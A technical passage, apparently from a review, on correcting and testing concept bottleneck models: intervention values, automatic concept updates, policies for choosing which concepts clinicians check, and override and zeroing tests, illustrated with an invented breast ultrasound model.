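Near-certain values aren't always harmful. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues compared several conventions on the bird photographs in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Their models randomly draw a 0 or a 1 for each concept according to its predicted probability, pass only these draws to f, and average the resulting predictions over many draws. A program corrected the concepts one by one, starting with the least certain, and the team averaged the species accuracy over the sequence of corrections.

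For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, this average was 0.9551 when the program wrote probabilities of 0 and 1, and 0.9550 with the training percentiles. It was slightly lower, at 0.9513, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, which makes sense because a concept corrected to 0.95 still reaches f as a 0 in one draw out of twenty.

The differences were much larger in a model whose training included corrections made with near-certain values. (This model also updates related concepts, by a method explained below.) Its average accuracy was 0.9708 when the program wrote near-certain values and 0.9036 when it wrote the training percentiles. Hoffmann and colleagues found no convention that was best for every model and recommend comparing them on the data at hand.

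Their results are consistent with those from breast ultrasound if the effect of a correction depends on the kind of value f received in training. An f trained on 0s and 1s can use a near-certain correction, but one trained on graded estimates may respond badly to it. Developers who rehearse corrections should also write the same values in the clinic as in rehearsal.

### Correcting a group of concepts together

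Many findings have more than two possible values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual approach, which turns a finding with k categories into k yes-or-no concepts, each with its own probability. The model doesn't force these concepts to be consistent. If a birdwatcher switches on "black wing" while "red wing" stays on, f receives a combination that may never have occurred in training.

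This is why Koh's program corrected all the possible wing colours together. A clinical system can do the same by asking once for the type of margin and filling in every margin concept from the answer. The breast ultrasound team avoided the problem by reducing each finding to two categories, but their model can't distinguish kinds of suspicious margin.

Grouping also affects how to read published results, because some researchers count each of the 112 bird attributes as one correction, while others count each of the 28 groups those attributes form.

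### Updating related concepts automatically

A group correction relies on concepts that exclude each other by definition, such as a well-defined margin and a poorly defined one. Other concepts are related only statistically. For example, a bird with a yellow breast often has a yellow belly. Several newer designs use these statistical relationships to spread one correction to other concepts, which the ordinary model does not do.

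*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small neural network between the correction and f. The network takes the whole list of concept values, including the user's corrections, keeps those corrections fixed and re-estimates the other concepts. Developers train it on simulated corrections, using the same concept labels as the original model, and can add it to a finished model without retraining g or f.

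On birds, a sequential model with this network reached its maximum accuracy of 93.9% after about 16 group corrections, compared with about 24 without it. On animal photographs, it needed 12 corrections instead of 19 to reach 98%. The improvement was small on celebrity faces. The network worked best when users corrected concepts in the same order as in training. When a program chose concepts at random, a network trained on random corrections clearly outperformed one trained on corrections that started with the least certain concepts.

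Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an explicit formula instead of a network. Their model predicts a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits, with a mean μ for each concept and a covariance Σ for each pair. If a user corrects concept i to the logit ηᵢ′, the mean for another concept j becomes

μⱼ′ = μⱼ + (Σⱼᵢ / Σᵢᵢ) × (ηᵢ′ − μᵢ).

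The update is therefore proportional to the size of the correction. Suppose the breast model used this rule, with a variance of 1 for the margin and a covariance of 0.4 between margin and shape. Changing the margin from 1.5 to −2.0 would lower the shape's logit by 1.4, from −0.5 to −1.9. The probability that the shape is suspicious would fall from 38% to 13%, although nobody had looked at the shape again. If the program instead wrote the near-certain value of −4.60 for the margin, it would fall to 5%. Under this rule, the choice of written value affects the prediction both directly and through the related concepts.

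The percentile rule can also push the update in the wrong direction, as Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out. Suppose the 95th percentile for the margin is 3.0, and g returns 3.5 for a lesion. The radiologist agrees that the margin is suspicious, so the program writes 3.0. This is lower than the model's own estimate, so the formula makes the shape look less suspicious.

To prevent this, the program searches for the value to write in. It picks the logit that best fits the user's answer without moving away from that answer or leaving a 99% confidence region around the model's prediction. For a single concept, this moves the logit by 2.58 standard deviations, so the margin's logit in the example would go from 1.5 to about −1.08. Any other concept then moves by at most 2.58 of its own standard deviations, however wrong the model was about the margin. The program uses this logit only to update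 the other concepts, and f receives the corrected concept as a 0 or 1.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues report that their model's accuracy rose faster with corrections than that of ordinary models, on synthetic data and two photo datasets, and was about the same without corrections. On the bird data, their search also worked better than the percentile rule. In the later comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues, near-certain values usually gave the best or nearly the best final predictions, while the search often gave more accurate concepts.

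Hoffmann and colleagues also showed that developers can add the covariances to an existing model. Training this extra part took about 12 minutes on the bird data, versus two hours for the original model. The addition raised the average accuracy over the sequence of corrections from 0.9551 to 0.9680. Switching it off restores the original predictions exactly, which they suggest could matter for a medical model that a regulator has already approved.

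Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, change the way the model reaches a prediction. Their networks assign an *energy* to each combination of image, concepts and label, with a low energy for parts that fit together:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y).

The terms measure how well the image fits the label, how well it fits the concepts, and how well the concepts fit each other and the label. The weights λ_c and λ_g set the balance between these terms. After a correction, the model holds the corrected concepts fixed and searches for the values of the remaining concepts and the label that together have the lowest energy.

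Even without corrections, the energy-based model got all 112 bird concepts right for 71.3% of photographs, compared with 39.6% for the best alternative. Its concepts also stayed more accurate than those of the other models at every level of correction. However, corrections improved its species predictions less than they improved those of an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Xu and colleagues explain that the ordinary model depends strictly on its concepts, so a few correct ones can make a large difference. In the energy-based model, E_class ties the label directly to the image even after a correction, so more accurate concepts do not guarantee a better species prediction.

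### When an automatic update misleads

All of these methods assume that the relationships in the training data hold for the patient at hand. Suppose most lesions with smooth margins also have regular shapes, but this patient's lesion has a smooth margin and an irregular shape. If g has estimated the shape correctly, the radiologist's correction to the margin will make the shape estimate worse and remove a warning sign from the list. Such updates are most likely to mislead in unusual cases, where a clinician's review is especially valuable.

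The bird results probably make automatic updates look more reliable than they would be in a clinic. After the majority vote, every bird of a species has the same labels, so a few attributes can nearly determine the rest. The animal photographs also have one list of attributes per species. The celebrity faces have labels for each photograph, and Singhi and colleagues found only a small improvement on them. They attribute this to the small number of concepts and noisy labels, which may be part of the reason. Automatic updates can still help when labels aren't shared by a whole class, since the stochastic models also improved on synthetic data and on photographs labelled individually.

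A wrong correction can spread like a right one. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that their method accounts for the model's uncertainty but not for the user's. If a radiologist gets the margin wrong, an ordinary model leaves the other findings unchanged, but a model with automatic updates may also revise the shape and echo pattern to fit the mistake. The revised list can then look more convincing than the original because its findings agree with each other.

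The newest of these designs, by Marcou and colleagues, contains 20 unnamed variables to make up for missing concepts, and a correction updates these along with the named ones. This may improve predictions, but clinicians can't check whether the changes to the unnamed variables are reasonable. Fixed rules, such as those in the glioblastoma model of Tarek and colleagues, are easier to check because the same arithmetic applies to every patient.

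Developers can limit the damage by showing the old value beside the new one for each finding that an update changes, and by letting the clinician undo each change. The software should also record which findings she has checked and agreed with, because Singhi's network protects only the values that a user has entered. If she agrees with the model's value for the shape and moves on without entering anything, a later correction to the margin can still overwrite that value.

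## Choosing which concepts a clinician should check

Confirming every finding in every case would leave nothing for later updates to overwrite, but clinicians rarely have time for it. The software therefore needs an *intervention policy*, a rule for choosing which concepts a clinician should check and in what order.

The simplest policies treat all patients alike. A program can pick concepts at random, as Koh's did for birds, or follow a fixed order, as it did for knees. To find a fixed order, developers correct each concept separately on validation data and start with the one that reduces the average error most. They keep that concept corrected and repeat the process to choose the next. A fixed order is easy to audit, and clinicians can memorize it. But if the margin comes first, the radiologist has to check it first on every scan, even when only the shape is unclear.

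### Uncertainty, contribution and expected change

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) defines rules that rank the concepts separately for each case. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the model's predicted probability that concept i is present.

Ranking by *uncertainty* puts first the concepts whose estimates are closest to one half. The usual measure is entropy:

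Hᵢ = −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) log₂ (1 − pᵢ).

Entropy is 1 when pᵢ is one half and 0 when pᵢ is 0 or 1. The reasoning for checking high-entropy concepts first is that uncertain estimates are the most likely to be wrong. However, entropy does not depend on f, so the clinician may check a finding that hardly affects the diagnosis.

Ranking by *contribution* puts first the concepts with the most weight in the current prediction:

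Cᵢ = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ × ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|.

The derivative ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ is how strongly the output for label j responds to a small change in concept i, and the sum runs over the possible labels. With a linear f and a single score, Cᵢ is the concept's value times its weight, ignoring the sign. This rule is poor at catching missed findings because, on a scale from 0 to 1, a finding the model missed has a value near zero and lands near the end of the list, however large its weight.

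Ranking by *expected change* tries out both possible answers before the clinician gives one:

Eᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) × D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + pᵢ × D(ŷ₁, ŷ).

Here ŷ is the current prediction, ŷ₀ is the prediction with concept i set to absent, and ŷ₁ is the prediction with it set to present. D measures how far apart two predictions are. Shin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. A concept scores highly if a plausible answer would change the prediction a lot. The program runs f about twice for every concept, which takes little time compared with the clinician's checking.

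### The breast lesion ranked by hand

The invented breast model predicts an 82% probability of a suspicious margin, 38% of a suspicious shape, 60% of a suspicious echo pattern and 52% of cancer. Suppose the software sets a concept's logit to 2.0 for "suspicious" and −2.0 for "not suspicious". Let D be the change in the probability of cancer, in percentage points.

If the radiologist called the shape suspicious, the probability of cancer would rise by 27.2 points, to 79%. If she called it not suspicious, it would fall by 18.1 points, to 34%. The expected size of the change is therefore 0.378 × 27.2 + 0.622 × 18.1 = 21.5 points. The same steps for the other findings give the last column of the table.

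| Concept | Uncertainty (entropy) | Contribution | Expected change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.69 | 1.20 | 16.3 |
| Shape | 0.96 | 0.25 | 21.5 |
| Echo | 0.97 | 0.12 | 14.0 |

The radiologist would check a different finding first under each rule. In this example the model got the margin wrong, and the margin ranks first by contribution and last by uncertainty. This shows a weakness of ranking by uncertainty, since the radiologist would check a confident mistake last, but one invented lesion can't show that ranking by contribution is better.

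The ranking also depends on the choice of D. The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives extra weight to large shifts, and a smooth margin would cut the probability of cancer from 52% to 6%. Using this divergence therefore moves the margin slightly above the shape, with scores of 0.106 and 0.101.

### How the rules compare on birds and skin disease

Shin and colleagues compared their rules by simulating corrections on the bird photographs, synthetic data and SkinCon, a set of skin disease images with concept labels from experts. Halving the error on birds required correcting 43 of the 112 attributes in random order, but only 12 when correcting the most uncertain ones first. On SkinCon, ranking by expected change did best, though its advantage over random order was smaller.

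The bird figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the uncertainty rule, because they count related attributes separately. When related attributes were grouped, halving the error required checking 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty.

No rule for choosing concepts was best in every setting. A rule that favours answers likely to make the final prediction more certain did worse than a random order on sequential and joint models trained on the bird data. On synthetic data, the same rule was worse than random when the classes formed smaller groups with similar concepts, but the best usable rule when those groups were larger. A builder therefore has to compare rules on their own data, as they do with the values written into the model.

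Choosing concepts in a good order also doesn't help if corrections make the model's predictions worse. With sequential and joint training, corrections on SkinCon increased the error whichever rule chose them. A rule that picks the concepts with the largest actual errors can't be used in practice, because it requires the true concept values, but it did exceptionally well in tests, which suggests that better policies are possible.

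A department with a list of scans to read can also check more concepts on some scans than on others. When Shin's program ranked the concepts of many bird photographs together, giving hard cases more checks than easy ones, most rules for choosing concepts reduced the error more than they did when every photograph got the same number of checks.

### Adding a cost per question

Some findings take longer to check than others, or need a more senior person. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, include this in the score for each concept:

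scoreᵢ = α × uncertaintyᵢ + β × importanceᵢ − γ × costᵢ.

The program requests the value of the concept with the highest score, enters the answer, reruns f and rescores the remaining concepts, repeating until it reaches a set budget. Developers choose the weights α, β and γ on validation data. The team measured uncertainty as entropy after calibrating the concept probabilities so that, for example, findings given a probability of 80% are present about 80% of the time.

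Importance is a version of expected change, but the published formula averages the possible changes before taking the absolute value, so rises and falls can cancel. For the margin in the breast example, a likely rise of 9.8 points and an unlikely fall of 45.6 points average to a fall of 0.3 points. The margin would therefore count as unimportant, although the radiologist's answer could change the diagnosis. On the bird dataset, a policy that used only this measure still did better than a fixed order, and combining it with uncertainty did better than either alone. Developers can avoid the cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging, as in the table above.

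The team tested the policy on birds, knee X-rays and the CheXpert chest X-rays. After consulting experts, they gave each CheXpert finding a cost of 1, 3 or 10, because a non-specialist can recognise a support device such as a pacemaker, while other findings need a radiologist. On all three datasets, the new policy did better than a fixed order, which did better than a random one. On CheXpert, taking account of cost improved accuracy further for the same total cost. For birds and knees, the costs were random numbers, so the cost-aware results there test only whether the calculation works.

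For five questions, Chauhan and colleagues report a gain of 5–10% over competitive baselines in their abstract and 20–25% over any fixed order in their results section. The lower figure is safer to plan with. On the knee data, a policy trained by reinforcement learning slightly outperformed theirs after the first few questions.

The bird examples also show a problem for clinical use. The policy selected the colour under a bird's tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of wings that were closed. The program could take the answers from its species-wide labels, but a person could not see them in the photograph. A finding can be uncertain because the image doesn't show it clearly, and then the clinician may be no better able to judge it than the model. On breast ultrasound, an uncertainty policy would probably often select the posterior features for a radiologist to check, though radiologists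 agree poorly on them. Penalising such findings in the policy's selection would help, as would letting the radiologist answer that she can't tell.

Developers can also divide the benefit of a check by the time it takes, instead of subtracting the time. If the shape took twice as long to check as the margin, its expected change of 21.5 points would come to 10.8 points per unit of time. The margin's would be 16.3, so the clinician would check the margin first.

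### Finding concepts worth checking together

Scoring concepts one at a time can miss pairs that matter only in combination. Suppose f predicts cancer if either the margin or the shape is suspicious, and the model has wrongly marked both as suspicious. Correcting both would reverse the prediction, but correcting only one leaves it unchanged, so each concept gets an expected change of zero.

*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such combinations by training small decision trees to imitate f, a technique called distillation. The trees take yes-or-no concepts, and each path through a tree uses at most three. For a given case, the program finds the path the case follows through each tree. It ranks these paths by how unevenly they contribute to the different labels' scores, then prompts the user to check the concepts on the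 top path.

The trees can replace f or only choose which concepts to check. When they replaced f, their accuracy on birds before any correction was 75.9%, compared with 79.8% for the original linear f, but they became more accurate than it after three groups of concepts were corrected. On a version of the bird data with different backgrounds in the test photographs, correcting seven groups made the trees as accurate as the linear f was after 30. Seven groups can require up to 21 answers, though. Part of the gain may also come from the values used for the corrections, because the trees received plain yes-or-no values while the linear f received training percentiles. When the trees only chose concepts and the linear f still made the predictions, they chose more useful concepts than a ranking based on the linear weights did.

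Shen and colleagues motivate their method with emergency rooms, but they tested it only on birds, news articles and restaurant reviews. A hospital would have to find out whether the trees pick combinations that make clinical sense.

### When more checks stop saving work

A policy also needs a stopping point. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) studies this with images of completed Sudoku boards, because a person checks a board in a known number of steps. The model has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that part contains every digit exactly once. A board is valid only if all 27 are true.

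The model labels a board itself when it is confident enough, and otherwise defers it to a person. The team set the confidence threshold on validation boards so that the model would be right on 99% of the boards it labelled. For a deferred board, a program ranked the concepts by expected change divided by cost, supplied the true value of the top one and reran f. It stopped when the model became confident or when it reached a limit on checks. The benefit is

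work saved = coverage − average share of concepts checked,

where coverage is the share of boards that the model ends up labelling. If it labels 70% of the boards and a person has checked 4% of all the concepts, it has saved 66% of the work.

At low resolution, where the handwriting is hard to read, the standard concept bottleneck model gave these results:

| Limit on checks per deferred board | Coverage | Work saved |
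|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| All 27 | 88.5% | 66.6% |

Raising the limit from three checks to 27 let the model label many more boards but saved no more work, because the extra checking cancelled out the extra coverage. With no limit, the program checked about 14 concepts per deferred board on average. The best limit was eight, and the team could have found a nearly optimal limit from the validation boards alone. An ordinary network, without concepts, labelled only 4.3% of the boards at the same accuracy target.

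Some of the checking was wasted because f had learned the rule imperfectly. It gave boards with two broken constraints an 89% probability of being valid, so about 29% of the deferred boards would have stayed deferred even if f had received all 27 true concept values. Where the rule is known, developers can write it into f instead of training f.

The right limit also depends on the accuracy target. With a target of 90%, the model labelled 94.5% of the low-resolution boards without any checks. Skirzyński and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to tasks such as document checking, where many conditions must hold at once, but diagnosis fits that pattern less well. Their measure also assumes that every answer is correct, and it counts a case as saved work only if nobody reviews it. Many hospitals would not accept unreviewed cases. A team can still use the formula with its own checking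 times to find the point at which further questions take more time than they save.

### Reusing a correction on another case

An ordinary correction affects only one case, so a clinician may have to correct the same kind of mistake every day. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory to the model. It stores each correction with an encoding of the image, the list of numbers that enters the last layer of g. For a new image, the program finds the closest stored encoding and, if the distance is below a threshold, applies the stored correction automatically.

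To test this on birds, the team stored simulated corrections for the test photographs and reused them on copies with changes such as blur, noise or different colours. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1%. Fine-tuning the model on correction data raised it to 74.7%, but a memory needs no retraining, and a user can inspect it and delete a bad entry. In a second test, the model classified handwritten digits as odd or even after training on data in which one digit was rare. Reusing corrections on new images raised accuracy from 91.2% to 94.0%. When the training data were balanced, the few remaining mistakes had too little in common for stored corrections to be reused.

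Neither test resembles reusing one patient's correction for another patient. A blurred copy shows the same bird, so the stored correction is still true, but two patients' lesions can look alike and differ in the finding that the radiologist corrected. The distance measure may not detect the difference, because it relies on the same encoding from which g predicted that finding incorrectly. If g can't distinguish a smooth margin from an irregular one on certain scans, the memory may copy "smooth" from one woman's scan to another's and lower the second woman's predicted probability of cancer without anyone having looked at the margin on her scan.

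On the altered bird images, the memory reused a correction in 0.84% of the cases that the model already had right, and missed 87% of the model's mistakes. At those rates, if a model were right about 9,000 of 10,000 patients, about 76 of those 9,000 would receive another patient's finding, and so would about 130 of the 1,000 it got wrong. Steinmann and colleagues also found that a larger memory wrongly reuses corrections more often, so the risk would grow as a hospital stored more corrections. They assume that every stored correction is right, but if a radiologist made a mistake, it could spread to every similar scan.

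The team also tested a safer use of the memory, in which it flags a new case that resembles past mistakes and leaves the correction to a person. On ordinary bird photographs, it detected the model's mistakes about as well as the model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.848 versus 0.837). It did clearly better than the model's confidence when the training photographs contained a misleading coloured patch (0.851 versus 0.774). In a clinic, the software could show the earlier scan and its correction beside the new scan so that the radiologist can decide whether the same finding applies.

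### Testing a policy with clinicians

All of these results come from simulations. Chauhan, Shin, Steinmann, Skirzyński and their colleagues used recorded labels or known true values to simulate the answers, and none of them asked clinicians to follow a policy. For the news articles and reviews, Shen's team used concept labels from three PhD students in statistics or computer science, who were not making decisions with the model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also used simulated answers for the small network they trained to pick concepts.

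A trial with clinicians could compare a patient-specific policy with a fixed order on the same cases, measuring the time taken and the accuracy of the final diagnosis. Clinicians might work faster with a fixed order because they know what comes next, which could offset some of the patient-specific policy's advantage in simulations. They might also stop looking at findings that the policy rarely selects. To detect mistakes the model makes with high confidence, the software can occasionally have clinicians check a concept chosen at random. The hospital could use their answers to estimate how often unchecked findings are wrong.

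## Testing a model by overriding or zeroing concepts

Such checks measure how often the concepts are wrong. A hospital also needs to know how f uses them, especially whether a finding that should be irrelevant can change a diagnosis. Test overrides can show this without anyone supplying true values.

### Changing one concept in one case

The simplest test takes one patient and one concept:

1. Record the predicted label and its probability.
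2. Replace the concept's value with the one that stands for the opposite answer, and rerun f.
3. Record the new probability and whether the label has changed.
4. Restore the original value before testing another concept.

*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knee model that detects a narrow joint space and bone spurs and predicts grade 2 arthritis. When the tester removes the bone spurs, the model still predicts grade 2, so it did not need the spurs for this prediction. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model labels a photograph "barbershop" because it has wrongly detected a sign with that word on it. Setting that concept to zero corrects the label and shows how much the prediction depended on the sign.

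Recording only whether the label changes loses information. The invented breast model gives a 52% probability of cancer and classifies both the margin and the echo pattern as suspicious. Overriding the margin to "not suspicious" (a logit of −2.0) lowers the probability to 6%, while overriding the echo pattern instead lowers it to 34%. Both overrides change the label because the probability falls below 50%, so a tester who recorded only labels would conclude that the two findings matter equally. An unchanged label also doesn't prove that f ignores a concept, because another finding may be enough on its own to keep the label the same.

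The concepts that the tester leaves unchanged can also make the result misleading. Suppose she sets a severely narrowed joint to normal but keeps the severe bone spurs and hardened bone. If no knee in the training data had this combination, f never learned a sensible grade for it, and the output may reveal little about how the model grades real knees. She can reduce the problem by changing all the findings that normally occur together, or by looking for recorded patients whose findings resemble the edited list.

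### Searching for the smallest set of changes

A clinician may instead want to know what would have to be different for the model to reach another diagnosis. The answer is a *counterfactual explanation*, and finding one takes a search, because nobody knows in advance which concepts to change. Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, built such a search into a debugging tool for medical imaging models at Iowa State University and the Mayo Clinic. The tester chooses a target label and a limit on how many concepts may change. The program then works as follows:

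1. It calculates the gradient of the target label's score for each concept, which is how strongly the score responds to a small change in that concept.
2. It ranks the concepts by the size of the gradient, ignoring the sign.
3. It writes 0 and then 1 for the top concept, and reruns f each time.
4. If neither value produces the target label, it tries all four combinations of 0 and 1 for the top two concepts, then all eight for the top three, and so on up to the limit.
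5. It returns the first combination that produces the target label.

Thapa and colleagues call the result minimal, but the search does not guarantee that it is. Suppose the score for "malignant" has to rise by 1. Ascites (fluid in the abdomen) has a weight of 3 and a predicted value of 0.95, so setting it to 1 adds only 0.15. Papillary projections (small growths on the wall of a cyst) have a weight of 2 and a predicted value of 0.1, so setting them to 1 adds 1.8, which is enough. The search changes ascites first because its weight is larger, then changes papillary projections too, and returns both concepts although the second alone would have been enough. A developer could fix this by restoring each returned concept to its predicted value in turn and keeping only the changes needed to flip the prediction.

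The number of combinations doubles with each added concept. A limit of ten concepts means at most 2,046 runs of f, which a computer finishes quickly, but a limit of 34, the number of concepts in the team's ovarian model, would allow more than 34 billion. If f is linear, its gradients are its weights, so the program ranks the concepts and tries them in the same order for every patient with the same target label.

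Unrealistic combinations are a greater risk here than with a single override, because the program tries many lists and keeps whichever produces the target label. Thapa and colleagues sorted numerical features into ranges. If each range is a separate concept, the search could switch on two ranges of the same measurement and describe a cyst that is both small and large.

Dominici and colleagues avoid the search by training a model to produce counterfactuals itself. The model generates a second concept list alongside its usual one. The second list should lead to a requested label while staying close to the first. For the grade 2 knee, a request for grade 1 might produce a list that removes the narrow joint space and keeps the bone spurs. On bird photographs, 99.0% of the generated lists led to the requested species, compared with 66.2% to 95.2% for four existing methods applied to a standard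 concept bottleneck model. The team also checked how closely the lists resembled those in the training data, since even a very short list of changes is of little use if the result is a combination of features no bird could have. Generating a list took a few seconds, whereas the slower methods took up to a few hours.

But this training also changes f, so the counterfactuals describe the new model. A hospital that wants to examine a model it already uses would still need to search for counterfactuals, preferably only among lists of findings that real patients have had.

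### The ovarian ultrasound and chest X-ray results

Thapa and colleagues' tool starts with an already trained image network. A linear map converts the network's features to the format used by BioMedCLIP, a model trained on about 15 million medical images paired with text, so the tool can relate them to written findings. A linear function f then makes the prediction from these concept values. For ovarian ultrasound, the team took 34 concepts from clinical records and used 525 scans for training and testing, plus 644 scans that differed from the training data. For chest X-rays, they took ten concepts from radiology reports and used 1,000 images covering five conditions.

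They also used the search to repair the model. Whenever the search found overrides that corrected a wrong prediction, they saved the edited concept list with the true label. They then fine-tuned f on these pairs and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Data and measure | Original network | Concept model before fine-tuning | Concept model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian, first test set: accuracy | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
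| Ovarian, second test set: accuracy | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| Ovarian, second test set: AUROC | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Chest X-rays: macro F1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

(The original network's chest X-ray score comes from a linear classifier fitted to its features.)

These changes are small. The second ovarian test set appears to be the one with 644 scans, which would make the rise in accuracy about eight scans. The AUROC on that set did not change. On the chest X-rays, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for consolidation but fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for oedema. Thapa and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also don't compare their method with ordinary further training on the same scans, so the results can't show that the edited concepts produced the improvement.

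The method may explain why so little changed. The search accepts an edited list only if f already assigns it the right label, so fine-tuning on these lists mostly makes f more confident in labels it already gets right. The search also doesn't check the edited values against the scan. If it removes papillary projections from the list for a benign cyst that has them, f learns that a cyst without projections is benign, and may still misclassify the real cyst.

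### Shortcuts, signs and causes

A flip shows that f depends on a concept for a particular patient, but f can depend just as heavily on a concept that happens to correlate with disease in the training data as on a real sign of disease. A flip alone therefore cannot isolate causal concepts from spuriously correlated ones, although Thapa and colleagues present their overrides as a way to do so.

An experiment by Dominici and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They made a set of artificial images in which an object's colour was closely correlated with its label, although its shape was the feature that should have mattered. In a standard concept bottleneck model, changing the colour had an average effect of 0.17 on the prediction, while the effects of the three shapes were between 0.13 and 0.16. Judged by effect alone, colour was the most important of these concepts. The researchers knew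 that it was a shortcut because they had planted it. (In their own model, its effect was only 0.02.)

In a hospital, that knowledge has to come from elsewhere. A gynaecologist can judge whether a concept should affect the diagnosis, and data from another hospital can show whether it still predicts disease there. Thapa and colleagues had clinical experts review the ovarian predictions and overrides, which is the right kind of check, but they report no figures from the review. A tester can override only the listed concepts. If f uses traces of the scanner type in the concept values, and no concept represents the scanner, no override will isolate the shortcut.

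A flipped prediction is also not evidence that the concept causes the disease. Ovarian cancer can cause ascites, for example, so ascites can be a good predictor of the cancer without causing it.

### Zeroing a concept for every patient

A single patient may be unusual, so testers also measure what happens across a dataset:

1. Measure the model's performance on patients kept out of training.
2. Set one concept to zero for all of them, and rerun f.
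3. Measure the performance again.
4. Repeat this for other concepts, including some that should not matter.

The drop in performance shows how much the finished model depends on the concept in this group of patients. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that removing a concept can help establish whether a model uses it, but not how. A small drop may mean that the concept is irrelevant, that a related concept carries the same information, or that the concept is rare. A finding that only 1% of patients have can barely affect overall accuracy, even if it decides the diagnosis for all of them. Testers should therefore measure performance separately for patients who have the finding.

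The fourth step matters because almost any damage to a model lowers its performance somewhat. Without this step, a reader would attribute the whole drop to the removed concepts. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) includes a comparison of this kind for an image classifier. Removing the five most important concepts reduced its accuracy on test images from 0.762 to 0.676. Setting random weights to zero instead reduced it to 0.734, about a third of that drop.

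Setting a concept to zero can also add a finding to a case. Zero may mean an absent finding, an even chance or an average patient, depending on the scale, and some concepts represent an absence. The model in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) learned a concept for the missing circle at the top of a handwritten 7. Setting it to zero made a circle appear in the model's reconstruction, which then looked more like a 9. Similarly, zeroing a concept called "well-defined margin" can give f the same input as a poorly defined margin would.

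Shin and colleagues measured how much harm the resulting combinations can do. They used only bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so true corrections could not have changed anything. Following a common practice, they then set the attributes of body parts not visible in each photograph to zero. The species error rose to more than seven times its original level. For example, if a black tern's wings were hidden, the zeros described a bird with colourless wings instead of black ones.

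The choice of number matters less if f is linear and produces a single score. When the tester overrides a concept with the same number for every patient, changing that number shifts all the scores equally and leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. The AUROC is therefore the same whether the tester writes zero, the mean or a percentile. The predicted probabilities and the accuracy at a fixed threshold still depend on the number.

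### Writing in deliberately wrong values

A model may have a concept layer and still make little use of the concepts themselves. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen when the steps from image features to concepts and from concepts to labels are both linear, because they combine into a single linear step from features to labels. The concept layer is then mathematically redundant, and the model can be accurate even if its concept values do not mean what their names suggest. Tapli and colleagues prevent this by putting a small nonlinear network before the concepts. The Mayo tool has a linear map to BioMedCLIP's format and a linear f, so it may have the same weakness.

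Testers can look for a bypass by comparing the effects of true overrides and deliberately wrong ones. If the final prediction depends on the concepts and their values mean what they should, true values should improve accuracy and wrong values should reduce it. Wrong values are useful because a good model already gets most concepts right, so true values change little. Testers also need the true values because changing even meaningless concept values can disrupt a prediction.

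Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, ran both halves of this test on photographs of birds, animals and celebrity faces. They compared a standard concept bottleneck model, a concept embedding model and a version of the standard model trained to keep the internal features behind each concept together. On birds, the embedding model gained less from true values than the other two and lost less from false values than the version with grouped features. This fits its design, because its vectors carry unnamed details of the image to f even after an override. Huang and colleagues caution that the test measures responsiveness and does not directly measure leakage. They trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

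A weak response can have other explanations, such as several concepts carrying the same information. A sharp fall in accuracy is also inconclusive if the written values are more extreme than any f received in training. In the breast ultrasound experiments, near-certain values reduced performance even when they were correct.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a version of the test that controls for part of this. A program edited the concepts labelled as present in each image. For comparison, it then shuffled the labels without changing the number of edits per image or the overall frequency of each concept.

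| Images | Accuracy without edits | With true labels | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and scenes) | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |

On bird images, it clearly matters which concepts the program edits. On ImageNet, true concept labels helped but shuffled ones did almost no harm, so a careful tester would look for what else supports those predictions.

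Overriding concepts tests f, which predicts the label from the concepts, but it can't reveal errors in g, which predicts the concepts from the image. To test g, Huang and colleagues edited a photograph of a bird to hide the parts that certain concepts describe. Several of those concepts' values rose when they should have fallen, though the model still named the right species.

### Masking and pruning concepts as a repair

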